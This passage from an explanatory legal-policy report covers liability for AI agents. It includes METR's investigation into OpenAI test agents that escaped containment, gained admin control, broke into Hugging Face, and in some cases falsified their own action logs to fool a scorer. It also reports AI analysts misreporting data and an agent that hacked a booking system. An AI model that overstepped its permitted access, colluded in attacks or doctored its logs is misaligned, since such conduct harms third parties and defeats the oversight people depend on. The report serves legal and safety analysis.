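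METR concluded that about 1,200 agents used the board, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% joined. In their reasoning, they described the attack as unethical and outside their task, but they joined because they thought it would help the group's research into cheating.

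METR thinks the agents were mainly trying to understand the scoring program. Hugging Face described the break-in as an attempt to get the test's answers, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

The most important finding for anyone who relies on audit logs is that agents tried to falsify their own. At least 20% of the agents in the transcripts expressed a clear interest in altering the record of their actions. About 7% succeeded in places, making a transcript show a command that had never run. All the fakes METR found were small, obvious trials, and in the cases it saw, the agents wanted to fool the scoring program, not people. They showed no interest in altering their written reasoning, which is one reason the investigators could learn so much about the plan.

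### What METR could not establish

Some of the limits came from the agreement. OpenAI chose the dates, 26 June to 13 July, and the two sides agreed on seven questions. The questions did not cover the message boards that agents had been using in training since May, or the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own infrastructure. They also did not cover how training had produced the behaviour, how well the safeguards had worked or whether OpenAI's planned fixes would help. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a full investigation should look for root causes in training and assess the developer's remedies, which could take weeks or months.

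The records also limited the investigation. The transcripts covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board, and some had lost material when the agents' working environments reset. OpenAI copied the board on 20 July, but agents had already gained powers over the system that stored it and could probably have edited or deleted messages on 19 July. METR thinks it unlikely that they did but cannot rule it out. If someone outside OpenAI had held hourly digital fingerprints of the board, the investigators could have checked whether messages had been changed.

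The largest problem was the volume of text. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, far more than the three investigators could read, so they had AI agents do much of the reading. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, and the investigators could check only some of it.

One AI analyst left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another reported differences between two sets of transcripts that did not exist. The analysts also tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about. For example, an attacking agent submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless description, and the analyst's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. METR found no sign that the model had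 lied to protect other agents, but was not confident it would have noticed such lies.

These mistakes are much more like the Keller case than the attack is. The analysts had a legitimate task and reported wrong conclusions, and people had too little time to check them. METR says a competent human researcher would have avoided most of these errors but could not have covered so much material in the time.

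### OpenAI's account of itself

OpenAI's report is 37 pages long and METR's is 91 (Fortune, 2026). The two reports cover different material, so comparing them is a poor way to check either one.

| | OpenAI's report | METR's report |
|---|---|---|
| Period | From May to the response in late July | Mostly 7 to 13 July |
| Main subject | How the break-in happened, early signs, planned fixes | How the agents reasoned, cooperated and falsified records |
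| Evidence | OpenAI's own systems and staff | Records and interviews that OpenAI provided |
| Outside help | Security firm CrowdStrike, METR and Redwood | None on OpenAI's conclusions; METR did not see its report in advance |

OpenAI (2026) had announced that its Safety and Security Committee would oversee the review, so the company was supervising the investigation into itself. Even so, OpenAI's report contains facts that embarrass the company and that METR's dates mostly excluded. OpenAI gives this sequence:

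- On 26 May, agents reached the internet when they should not have been able to. Around the same time, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and instances of forbidden internet access.
- On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using a message board. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it.
- On 5 July, staff discovered that agents had taken administrator-level control of a shared software service. OpenAI took the service offline and fixed the weaknesses it had found.
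- On 7 July, OpenAI resumed the tests. Agents got out again the next day through a different flaw that nobody had known about.
- Between 11 and 13 July, agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's live systems.
- On 19 July, OpenAI noticed suspicious activity inside its own network. It linked this to Hugging Face the next day.

OpenAI writes that its incident-response leaders did not grasp the significance of the agents' messages in early July, and that some early signs could have led to a faster response. These admissions are fairly credible because they could cost the company money in court. Its statement that the incident did not affect its own customers' data is less surprising and harder for an outsider to check. Hugging Face said the agents had accessed five customer datasets on its side.

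The two reports also describe the agents' purpose differently. OpenAI's introduction calls the attack a byproduct of the models "attempting to solve" the evaluations. METR found that many of the agents had already concluded their tasks were impossible and were looking for a way to fake success. OpenAI does discuss cheating later in its report, but someone who read only the introduction would think the agents had just been trying too hard to complete their tasks.

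### California's allegations

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation after the attack. The California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) announced the subpoena at the end of September. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes a coalition of 15 states. A public-interest law nonprofit also filed a suit in California, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*.

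On 16 November 2026, California Attorney General Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on two areas of law. It contains allegations that OpenAI has yet to answer at trial.

The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. California alleges that OpenAI told the public it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight while it was breaking its own policies and missing signs that agents had escaped.

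Public nuisance covers interference with rights that a community or a large number of people share. This claim looks harder, because the Hugging Face attack hit a few companies and ended in July. California therefore alleges that OpenAI's tests are a continuing danger to any computer connected to the internet. It says OpenAI's agents have also attacked code databases, public information websites and foreign government databases holding health information. The California Attorney General's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) argues that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's "unsafe experiments".

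### Was the attack foreseeable?

California argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in an environment with known weaknesses. The state also dismisses talk of "rogue" AI as science fiction, anticipating a defence based on the agents' autonomy. California law already restricts that defence.

OpenAI's own dates support much of this claim. By 5 July its staff had seen agents reach the internet without permission and take over an internal service. A company can expect agents that have escaped before to try again, even if it cannot predict which flaw they will use. This weakens OpenAI's possible reply that, before restarting, it fixed the weaknesses it knew about, and that nobody knew about the next one.

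Both sides agree that OpenAI switched off safeguards for these tests. OpenAI says it had to, because the tests would not otherwise show how dangerous a model could be. That is a good reason to run such tests, but it also makes containment more important. The two sides disagree about whether OpenAI's containment and monitoring were good enough for models without their usual safeguards.

The parties also seem to disagree about who told whom. According to California, OpenAI claims it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face informed it. OpenAI reports that it noticed the activity, made the connection and then informed Hugging Face. In either version, Hugging Face detected the break-in first, because it had cut the agents off on 13 July and disclosed the intrusion on 16 July.

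### Eighty incidents or 27

California alleges that OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. According to Xinhua, the state also alleges that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents", according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026).

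The gap of at least 53 incidents would be serious if OpenAI had led people to believe that 27 was the full count. It would matter less if the larger number included brief escapes that harmed nobody and the smaller one covered only events affecting outsiders. A court would need to know how OpenAI defined a loss of control for each figure. Bonta's phrase could also suggest 80 attacks like the one on Hugging Face, which the complaint's opening does not allege.

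California alleges that OpenAI has refused to give details of every incident and has answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. If this is true, METR, a nonprofit with no legal powers, received more than a thousand unredacted transcripts while the state's attorney general received very little. The difference makes sense from OpenAI's side because METR had accepted limits on its questions and on what it could publish, whereas a prosecutor can use whatever it receives as evidence. But the state can ask a court to enforce its demands, and the lawsuit gives it another way to get OpenAI's internal records.

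### What California wants, and OpenAI's reply

California is asking the court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices and remove the danger. It also seeks the return of any money OpenAI improperly obtained, any profits from the alleged violations, and civil penalties of up to $2,500 for each violation by each defendant.

The penalty would depend on how a court counted violations. If it counted each of 80 incidents once against both defendants, the maximum would be $400,000. If it counted a misleading statement once for each of one million people reached, the maximum would be $5 billion. Courts have some freedom in how they count, so neither figure is a forecast.

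None of these remedies is designed to compensate Hugging Face. The state is suing on behalf of the public, so Hugging Face would have to bring its own claim to recover the cost of investigating the attack and repairing its systems.

OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri said the company had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand what had happened, and that the suit appeared to single it out over a problem every major AI lab had identified. He said OpenAI would keep working with the state and sharing information (Farrell, 2026, *Open AI hit with lawsuit in California over Hugging Face rogue agent*).

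Evidence that OpenAI's precautions matched its competitors' would help the company, as similar evidence did when the Georgia court dismissed Mark Walters's claim. But if every major lab has seen agents misbehave in this way, OpenAI will find it harder to argue that the attack was a surprise.

### Consumer law, hacking law and intent

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, treats the company as answerable. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, told a Reuters event on 25 September that when a tool does what someone told it to do, nobody asks what to do about the tool. Zweifel-Keegan reports in *A view from DC* that Ferguson thinks describing agents as people helps companies avoid liability for what they caused.

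Ferguson had previously been wary of using consumer law against AI developers. In 2024 he opposed the FTC's order against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could generate fake reviews, and the agency later withdrew the order under his leadership. The two positions are compatible because Rytr's customers would have decided to post the fake reviews, whereas OpenAI ran the Hugging Face agents itself.

His comparison is too simple for this case, though. OpenAI did not tell its agents to attack Hugging Face, and its instructions ruled out the methods they used. A company may still have to answer for something it did not ask its tool to do, but the reason is that it chose to run the tool without adequate controls.

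Ferguson also said that "audit trails tell the real story". Zweifel-Keegan infers that companies will need unalterable logs of who authorised a task, what permissions the agent had and which limits applied. He calls this a de facto federal standard, which seems premature when it is based on a remark at a conference.

Hacking law fits less well. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told a Senate subcommittee in the same period that an agent's actions are not independent of its creators, but that civil and criminal hacking laws are poorly suited to handling those actions. The main federal statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, applies only to people who "intentionally access" a computer without permission.

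Nobody at OpenAI is known to have intended the break-in. The agents' transcripts contain what looks like intent, including plans to get into Hugging Face, but an agent is not a legal person and cannot commit the offence, so prosecutors would need evidence of a person's intent. The case would be stronger if an employee had realised that agents were attacking Hugging Face and let them continue, though failing to stop an attack is different from intending one. Victims can also sue under the statute, but it expressly excludes claims for negligently designed software.

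This is close to the gap Matthias described, and the gap is wider for a confident error. The Keller agent had permission to use the bank's systems and no plan to harm anyone, so hacking law would not cover its conduct even if it were a person. Consumer law is more useful here because a company can break it unintentionally. But an FTC unfairness claim requires substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid.

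### Investigators who need an invitation

The Hugging Face investigation depended on OpenAI's consent. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's report, and it allowed only 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, although METR's private version had more than 100. It also cut some details about how the research model had been trained and used. METR stated at the start of its report that OpenAI had removed nothing else important to METR's conclusions. Such a statement is valuable because readers otherwise cannot know whether a redaction hides a trade secret or the main finding.

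METR also disclosed that its staff knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected some of their decisions about drafting and redaction. They stand by their conclusions. Investigators of American plane crashes have less reason to worry about how companies will react, because the law lets them demand evidence and they do not need the manufacturer's permission to publish.

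Newer arrangements offer longer-lasting access. Anthropic announced its terms in October and describes them in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). OpenAI announced its terms in November and describes them in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026).

| Arrangement | Access | Control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at OpenAI, July and August | Six days on site; records OpenAI supplied | OpenAI could remove any non-public information |
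| METR at Anthropic, October | Six METR staff with access similar to employees' | Anthropic has no veto but can require narrow redactions |
| Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire at OpenAI, November | Depends on the scope agreed with each | OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays |

Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks. METR's staff may see as much as those examiners do, but bank examiners have legal authority and a bank cannot end their examination, whereas METR works at Anthropic by agreement. Anthropic's other evaluators get less access and have narrower rights to publish, so METR's terms are not typical even at Anthropic.

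Reuters (2026) reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have also agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the companies may have to choose auditors before anyone has decided what counts as a good result. The commitments are voluntary, but Zweifel-Keegan thinks the FTC could act against a company that breaks them.

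### Who pays the checker, and who can sue it

METR took no fee from OpenAI, in line with its usual policy, which removes one reason to be lenient. But it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000, and higher usage limits, without which it could not have analysed the transcripts so quickly. The investigators therefore depended on OpenAI for both the evidence and the models they used to analyse it.

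That sum comes to roughly $300 per transcript. Investigating a single closed account would be a much smaller job for a bank, since the Keller agent's log is a few lines long. Outside investigators could examine less spectacular failures too, but someone at the bank would have to give them the log.

Companies will presumably pay the auditors they hire, as they pay accountants. These audits can still be useful, but an auditor may lose a client if it reports something the company dislikes. Quinn Emanuel was in the same position when it investigated Cruise.

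An evaluator's duty to people who rely on its work is less clear. Someone who lost money after trusting a careless report could try to sue for negligent misstatement, but METR's long list of limits would make that difficult. An auditor that certified a company's controls without such limits would be easier to sue. Some risk of being sued would encourage care, but too much could lead evaluators to avoid the most dangerous systems or publish nothing definite.

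The FTC has reportedly opened a formal investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, covering controls on agents, the handling of consumer data and incidents in which agents left their test environments. An investigation is not a finding of wrongdoing, and the FTC may want METR's records without suspecting it of any. But being investigated by the same regulator could make METR and the two companies it evaluates more cautious about what they write down and share.

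### Does anyone check the model's self-assessment?

METR's seven questions concerned the models, their instructions, their actions, their reasoning, concealment, cooperation and the influence of the test. None covered how often an agent was right when it judged its own work.

The transcripts could probably provide part of the answer. Many agents wrote that their task was impossible, and some of the tasks were. Researchers could compare each agent's verdict, and how confident it sounded, with what experts later established about the task. This would produce calibration and discrimination figures like those of Kaddour and colleagues, for agents under much more pressure. The comparison would be hard to make because even specialists struggle to prove that a piece of software cannot be exploited in a particular way.

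METR's staff at Anthropic have the kind of access such a test would need. Whether OpenAI's four assessors could run one depends on the scope each has agreed. The White House standards cover internal controls, so an auditor applying them might confirm that a company trains its staff, keeps logs and reviews incidents, even if the company's agent still reports 90% confidence in work that fails.

A bank choosing an agent should therefore check what an independent evaluation measured before relying on it. An evaluator may have good evidence that a model rarely tries to escape a test environment, but none about whether the model can distinguish between two people named Maria Keller.

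## The 2026 statement of English law: when is relying on an AI system careless?

English courts have given companies almost no guidance on how much checking is enough when they know their AI agent will sometimes be wrong. On 7 July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce (UKJT), an industry-led group of lawyers under the senior judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, published its view of the law in *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*. The statement, drafted by six barristers including Lavy and Munden, covers unintended harm, which includes harm caused by confident errors.

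The statement does not bind any court. But Whittaker, who advised on it, writes in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* that judges have often cited the UKJT's earlier statements on cryptoassets and digital securities.

The UKJT thinks existing law can deal with AI. Contracts will settle most disputes between companies that supply and use it, and negligence will settle most of the rest. Maria Keller's daughter may not need to prove negligence to get her balance back, because an English bank that moves a customer's money without authority must generally restore it, however careful it was. Negligence matters more to a patient whose hospital used a faulty tool, or to anyone who wants to claim against a company further up the supply chain.

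### Who owes a duty

Using AI makes little difference to an existing duty. In the UKJT's example, a radiologist owes the patient the same duty of care whether or not software helps to read the scan.

A&O Shearman reports that the integrator that built the software may also owe the patient a duty if it knew, or should have known, that the tool's errors were likely to exist, to be hard for radiologists to spot and to cause harm. A confident error is almost by definition hard to spot, because nothing in the output marks it as doubtful.

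The UKJT is more protective of companies that develop general-purpose models. In most circumstances it does not expect them to answer for unforeseeable or insufficiently tested uses, since customers can use such a model for so many purposes. But tidying customer records is an ordinary office task, and a developer that advertises its model for office work could hardly call that use unforeseeable. The developer's better defence is that it had no close relationship with the bank's customers. English courts are reluctant to find a duty to an unlimited class of people, and members of IMDA's working group in Singapore had the same worry about a duty owed to the whole world.

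The UKJT suggests that an integrator that has sent out updates to fix safety risks may be more likely to have taken on a duty of care. This could discourage integrators from issuing fixes. A&O Shearman found the suggestion surprising but noted some support in a 2023 case, in which the Court of Appeal thought cryptocurrency developers might owe duties partly because they actively updated the software. The firm doubts that integrators will stop issuing fixes, because leaving a known fault in place makes harm more likely and could itself be a breach.

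### What reasonable care requires

A defendant breaches the duty by doing less than a reasonable person in the same position would have done. Courts compare professionals with competent members of their profession, and will look at expert evidence and guidance from professional bodies. The Royal Institution of Chartered Surveyors has already issued guidance on using AI, according to Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026).

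The UKJT thinks a professional is likely to be negligent if they adopt a new or untested system without investigating it, or if they do not oversee its output at all. Failing to tell a client where AI was used may also be a breach. Anyone who uses AI to serve others should understand it well enough for the job.

The point about oversight is hard to apply to agents. If a person had to review everything an agent did, every company that let one work unattended would be careless, even if the agent only sorted photographs. A court would more plausibly require oversight in proportion to the possible harm. Closing somebody's bank account without review looks careless by that standard, especially when the agent never retrieved a date of birth.

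A professional can also be negligent for not using AI. The UKJT gives the example of a radiologist who does not use a system that would have detected a cancer. As tools improve, doctors could be careless in trusting a system too much or in ignoring it.

Kaddour and colleagues found that asking several models for a second opinion can be worthless, even though it may sound like reasonable care. Before any work began, their three coding models agreed on whether an attempt would succeed in 87% of cases, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right. The models were too optimistic, so a company that relied on their agreement would have had no effective check.

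### One unpredictable error among many predictable ones

Suppose the bank's agent closes 10,000 accounts a year and gets 0.5% of them wrong. Any particular closure is 99.5% likely to be correct. If the errors are independent, the chance of getting through the year without a single one is

$$(1-0.005)^{10{,}000} \approx 1.7 \times 10^{-22}$$

The bank can expect about 50 wrong closures, but nobody can say in January that the Kellers' will be one of them. The harm was foreseeable if the bank only had to foresee that about 50 closures would be wrong, but not if it had to foresee the Kellers' in particular.

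The argument that the rate is enough relies on the rule that a defendant must foresee the type of harm but need not foresee how it happens. IMDA gives the example of a company whose trading agent causes losses by stealing from other users' accounts. The company might not have foreseen theft, but it could have foreseen financial loss from bad trading, and that may be enough.

The opposing argument is that an organisation can know it will hurt someone without being negligent. Helmreich and Pritchard point out that ambulance services, airlines and hospitals can hardly operate without occasionally injuring or even killing people, yet this alone does not make them negligent. If knowing the error rate were enough for liability, a hospital would have to pay for every death it could have predicted statistically. That would amount to strict liability, which is why the Georgia judge refused to hold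 OpenAI negligent simply for releasing a model it knew would produce false information.

Both arguments are sound, but they concern different parts of the claim. The known error rate makes the harm foreseeable, so the bank cannot defend itself by saying it never expected this particular mistake. But the rate does not prove a breach, so the daughter still has to identify something a careful bank would have done, such as comparing dates of birth.

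The UKJT's test for autonomous acts leaves room for argument about how to describe the mistake. Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) quotes the UKJT's view that a developer or deployer is "highly likely" to be liable "unless acts of the kind in question were unforeseeable". The bank plainly could have foreseen "closing the wrong account", but it could more easily argue that "mistaking a daughter for her mother because they share a name" was unforeseeable. The broader description seems right, because a defendant could make almost any accident unforeseeable by describing it in enough detail.

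What counts as foreseeable can also change quickly. In May 2026, IMDA's group thought it arguable that an agent hacking a server to book its user a class was too abnormal for anyone to expect. In August, Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) reported that an Australian user's agent had allegedly hacked a booking system to get its user into a sold-out fitness class, bumping another person. The next company to sell such an agent will find it harder to argue that it could not have foreseen this kind of hacking.

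Rane (2026) argues that AI systems fail in ways that differ from human failures, so people cannot foresee them by instinct, and that the companies best able to discover these failures by testing have the least incentive to do so. English law partly addresses this by taking into account what a defendant should have known. A bank that never tested its AI agent cannot use its ignorance as a defence if a reasonable bank would have tested it. However, the claimant may still struggle to prove what those tests would have found.

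### What a precaution is worth

American lawyers sometimes express reasonable care as a comparison of costs. Judge Learned Hand proposed it in 1947, in a case about a barge that broke loose with nobody aboard. A defendant is careless if it skips a precaution for which

$$B < P \times L$$

where $B$ is the cost of the precaution, $P$ is the probability of the harm it would prevent and $L$ is the size of the loss. English courts weigh the same things, along with others, but without treating them as an equation.

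In the experiment by Kaddour and colleagues, the bug-hunting review cost $29 more per 100 tasks than the ordinary one. With agents that failed 72% of their tasks and a passing mark of 0.7, that extra $29 would have stopped about 19.4 more faulty results, or about $1.50 for each one. If an undetected fault costs more than that on average, the bug-hunting review saves money.

Few faults in business software cost less than $1.50. But the answer depends on how often the agent fails. If the better review still stopped the same share of failures, the calculation would change as follows:

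| Tasks that fail | Extra faults stopped per 100 tasks | Fault cost at which the review pays |
|---|---|---|
| 72% | 19.4 | $1.49 |
| 10% | 2.7 | $10.74 |
| 1% | 0.27 | $107 |
| 0.1% | 0.027 | $1,074 |

So a company could reasonably do less checking as its agent improves, unless the remaining mistakes are expensive. If correcting a wrongly closed account costs $200, the review would be worth buying as long as more than about one closure in 190 was wrong.

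The calculation omits the cost of the time people spend checking the work that the review holds back, some of which will be good. Suppose the stricter review stops 19.4 more faulty patches and five good ones, and a programmer spends $10 worth of time on each. The total cost is then about $273 and the break-even point rises to $14, which is nine times the first figure but would still be a bargain for most companies.

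It also leaves out the option of raising the passing mark. For GPT, looking for bugs lowered the scores of good and bad patches alike by about 12 points, so raising the passing mark in the cheaper review from 0.7 to about 0.82 would probably have held back a similar number of patches at no extra review cost. A company could argue that reasonable care did not require the bug-hunting review, but it would then have to explain why it hadn't raised the passing mark either. A higher mark would not have worked for Gemini, because nearly all its scores were close to 100%.

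A more basic objection is that some losses have no agreed price. Simons, in *Negligence*, uses the "mythical" version of the Ford Pinto case, in which strengthening the fuel tanks of 12.5 million cars at $11 each would prevent 180 deaths and 180 serious burn injuries. That is $137.5 million, or about $764,000 per death prevented, even if the injuries are ignored. Simons asks whether reasonableness must mean maximising a total in this way. Money is a fair measure of the harm from a bounced rent payment, but a patient whose tumour was missed could reasonably object to having that harm measured in money.

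### Proving that the missing check mattered

A claimant also has to prove causation, usually by showing that the loss would not have happened but for the breach. This is easy for the Kellers, because comparing dates of birth would almost certainly have stopped the closure. It is much harder when the missing precaution would have caught only some errors.

Suppose a company relied on the cheaper review, which approved a faulty patch, and a client suffered a loss. The client persuades a court that a careful company would have used the bug-hunting review. Per 100 tasks, the cheaper review approves about 52 faulty patches, and the bug-hunting review would have reduced that by about 19, or 37.5%. On those averages, the bug-hunting review would probably have approved the patch too, and an English civil court generally requires a probability above 50% that the carelessness caused the loss. Every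 client in this position could lose their case, even though the company's carelessness had harmed more than a third of them.

A client could avoid relying on averages by running the better review on the actual patch. The UKJT accepts that simulations with different inputs or safeguards may help to prove causation. This works only if someone kept the patch and the model. If the company failed to keep relevant records, a court can draw inferences against it or treat the claimant's evidence more generously.

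English law also has exceptions to the usual test:

- In Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services (2002), science could not establish which employer's asbestos had caused a worker's cancer. The House of Lords held that materially increasing the risk was enough. Courts have not applied this rule outside personal injury, though the UKJT notes that some lawyers think they should.
- When several parties' breaches combine to cause one harm, and none was necessary or sufficient alone, proof that a defendant materially contributed may be enough. The UKJT sees no reason in principle why this could not apply to AI.

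The Fairchild rule would solve the client's problem with the 37.5%, but a court would have to extend it to financial loss first.

Proving carelessness may not require an explanation of the model's reasoning. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Axios that if a self-driving car runs a red light, a court may reasonably infer fault from that without access to the underlying data. The inference is strong because careful driving should almost never involve running a red light. It is weaker for a wrong answer from a language model, which may occur however careful everyone was. The Keller closure falls between these two cases. A court might infer carelessness because banks have simple ways to tell customers apart, but a bank with good test records could rebut the inference.

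A court can reduce the damages if the claimant was partly at fault, though the UKJT stresses that this never removes liability entirely. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* gives two of the UKJT's examples: a user who ignores the supplier's warnings and one who fails to step in when errors first appear. The daughter did neither, but a business that noticed three wrong closures on Monday and let the agent continue until Friday could recover less from a supplier.

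### When the company itself was careful

The UKJT confirms that vicarious liability does not fill the gaps left by negligence law, because an AI system cannot commit a legal wrong. American law presents the same obstacle. *Insuring emerging risks* (2025) suggests that courts could plausibly extend employers' liability to AI agents, but the Institute for Law & AI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* notes that the doctrine applies only when the employee has committed a tort.

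A non-delegable duty is more useful to victims. In the UKJT's example, an NHS trust uses an AI diagnostic tool built by an outside company, and a fault in the tool harms a patient. The trust could be liable even if it took every reasonable step. It would then have to seek a contribution from the company under a 1978 statute that lets parties liable for the same damage share the cost.

For the patient, this comes close to strict liability. But in the Woodland swimming case, the education authority's duty was to make sure that whoever ran the lesson took care, so it was liable only if somebody had been careless. It is unclear what a court would do if both the trust and the integrator had been careful and the tool still missed the tumour. Banks are less likely to owe such a duty than hospitals and employers, the UKJT's standard examples, so the daughter cannot count on one.

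### Statements by chatbots

A claim for negligent misstatement requires that somebody made or adopted the false statement. The UKJT thinks this will usually be the business that presents a chatbot as speaking on its behalf, not the developer of the model, which fits the Air Canada ruling. A clear notice that nobody reviews the output makes liability less likely, but the provider may still be making an implied promise about how well it developed and tested the tool.

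Deceit is much harder to prove, because a person must have intended the falsehood or been reckless about it. A company that honestly believed its chatbot was accurate has not committed deceit, however confident the chatbot sounded.

Mishcon de Reya reports that a company is more likely to count as the publisher of a defamatory statement if someone reviewed it manually first. Stopping review to avoid this would rarely help, because deliberately using AI to publish statements in the course of business also points to liability. Whittaker adds that several common defences are unavailable when no human reviewed a wholly AI-generated statement.

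### California's ban on blaming the AI

The UKJT treats autonomy mainly as a reason for liability. It compares an AI developer with a knife manufacturer, which is generally not liable for a stabbing because the criminal made an independent decision. When an AI acts autonomously, there may be no other person to hold responsible, so the UKJT thinks the developer or deployer is likely to be liable. Pinsent Masons concludes that developers of more autonomous systems face more legal risk. But according to A&O Shearman, the UKJT also acknowledges that courts may struggle to hold providers of the most autonomous systems liable unless the law develops.

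California has dealt with part of the question by statute. Its ban on blaming the AI's autonomy, section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code, began as Assembly Bill 316. The California Legislature's *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025) records that the bill was last amended on 2 September 2025, when the Senate clarified which defences and evidence remain available. Defendants can still rely on:

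- any other affirmative defence, for example that the claimant sued too late or knowingly accepted the risk
- evidence about causation, such as proof that a human clerk closed the account
- evidence that nobody could have foreseen the harm
- evidence that another person or company was at fault

Baker Botts calls the ban "narrow but targeted", which seems right. The statute removes a defence but does not create a new claim, so if Maria Keller were in California, she would still have to prove negligence or find another legal basis for suing. Her bank could not argue to the jury that the agent acted on its own. It could still argue that the integrator should have made the product look up dates of birth, so the dispute would be about the two companies' conduct rather than the agent's.

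California courts will have to distinguish the permitted argument about foreseeability from the forbidden one about autonomy, which will be difficult. A defendant that says "nobody could have predicted what this agent would do" is presenting evidence about foreseeability, but the reason it gives may well be the agent's autonomy.

### Fault or strict liability

The UKJT describes existing law, under which the victim usually bears the loss if nobody was at fault and no contract covers it. IMDA's working group was freer to consider alternatives. Its members came from government, universities, law firms and companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, though they did not speak for their employers. They agreed that ordinary negligence law could handle many cases but disagreed about strict liability.

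Supporters of strict liability said it would compensate victims without making them trace a fault through training, product design and deployment. One company could pay the victim first and then recover shares from the others. Opponents feared that open-ended liability would keep firms out of the market and that users would become careless because someone else would pay. They also objected that strict liability treats a company that invested in testing the same as one that didn't.

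That last objection is weaker than it looks, because if testing works, the careful company causes fewer accidents and pays less. Strict liability also removes the causation problem with partial precautions, because the client would have to prove only that the faulty patch caused the loss, not that a missing review would have caught the fault. The company, which knows its own costs and error rates, would decide which precautions were worth paying for, rather than a court.

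The fear of unlimited liability is more serious. The group considered restricting strict liability to high-risk uses or to consumers, capping the amount, or limiting how many steps removed from the agent a victim could be. A limit of one step might cover the daughter but not the landlord who was waiting for her rent.

Existing strict liability rules are imperfect models. Some of IMDA's members compared an agent's unexpected behaviour to the flood in Rylands v Fletcher (1868), where water from a reservoir entered a neighbouring mine. Under the rule from that case, anyone who brings something dangerous onto land can be liable if it escapes, even if they were not careless. Other members did not want to class AI agents as dangerous things.

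Animals may be a closer comparison, because they too act without a person choosing each movement. Under England's Animals Act 1971, the keeper of a dangerous species such as a tiger is liable for the damage it does, while the keeper of a dog is, broadly, strictly liable only for a dangerous trait that the keeper knew about. A bank whose tests showed that its agent merges relatives' accounts would be like a keeper who knew that their dog bites. But this rule would give banks a reason never to test, which is the incentive that worries Rane.

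A 2026 forum post, *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI*, proposes treating whatever an AI does as if the company deploying it had done it. This would close the gap in vicarious liability. The company would not have to pay for every mistake, because some human mistakes are not negligent. But a court would surely find a bank clerk careless for closing the daughter's account after comparing only names and addresses.

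Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that American courts probably won't impose strict liability on AI makers under current law if they see AI as socially useful. Claimants would then have to prove negligence in testing, release, monitoring or safeguards, which is harder while the industry is still working out what reasonable practice is. Calo still expects negligence law to push companies towards better testing, as it has in computer security. Ramakrishnan also defends negligence law, with qualifications, as the most flexible tool for governing these models.

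A less hopeful view, published in Noema, is that developers are liable only if they skip well-established precautions that would have prevented the harm, even when their own engineers expect the safeguards to fail. This limit on liability is a real weakness for the newest models, because few precautions are well established for them. It matters less for a bank, because comparing dates of birth is a well-established precaution.

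The policy argument is partly about which uses of AI should survive. Technology lobbyists say strict liability would make it hard or impossible for American companies to innovate, according to The Washington Post's *Who takes responsibility for AI?* The Guardian's *AI and Liability* (2026) acknowledges that some AI lawyers and doctors might become unprofitable if companies were answerable for them, and considers that acceptable.

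The second position is more convincing for mistakes inside an assigned task. The bank saves money on every account the agent closes, and it can count the errors and set aside money or buy insurance to cover them. If 50 wrong closures cost more than the agent saves, the bank profits only because its customers bear the losses. The lobbyists' case is stronger when the possible harm is too large and varied to insure, as it may be for the developer of a general-purpose model. Lior, by contrast, thinks the leading AI labs are often best placed to bear primary responsibility, with the companies that host and deploy their models sharing it when their choices contribute to the harm.

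The Consumer Protection Act 1987 already imposes strict liability for faulty AI in a robot or a car, so a person it injures can claim without proving carelessness. The Act probably does not cover the same software supplied online, though the EU's new rules will. The Law Commission is reviewing whether the Act should cover it too.

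## The EU Product Liability Directive: compensation without proof of carelessness

From 9 December 2026, people in the EU injured by faulty software can claim compensation without proving that anyone was careless. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, replaces rules from 1985 that left it unclear whether software was a product. It makes manufacturers pay for damage caused by defective products, including AI systems. But it covers only a few kinds of loss, and excludes purely financial losses and the loss of a company's records.

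### Where and when the rules apply

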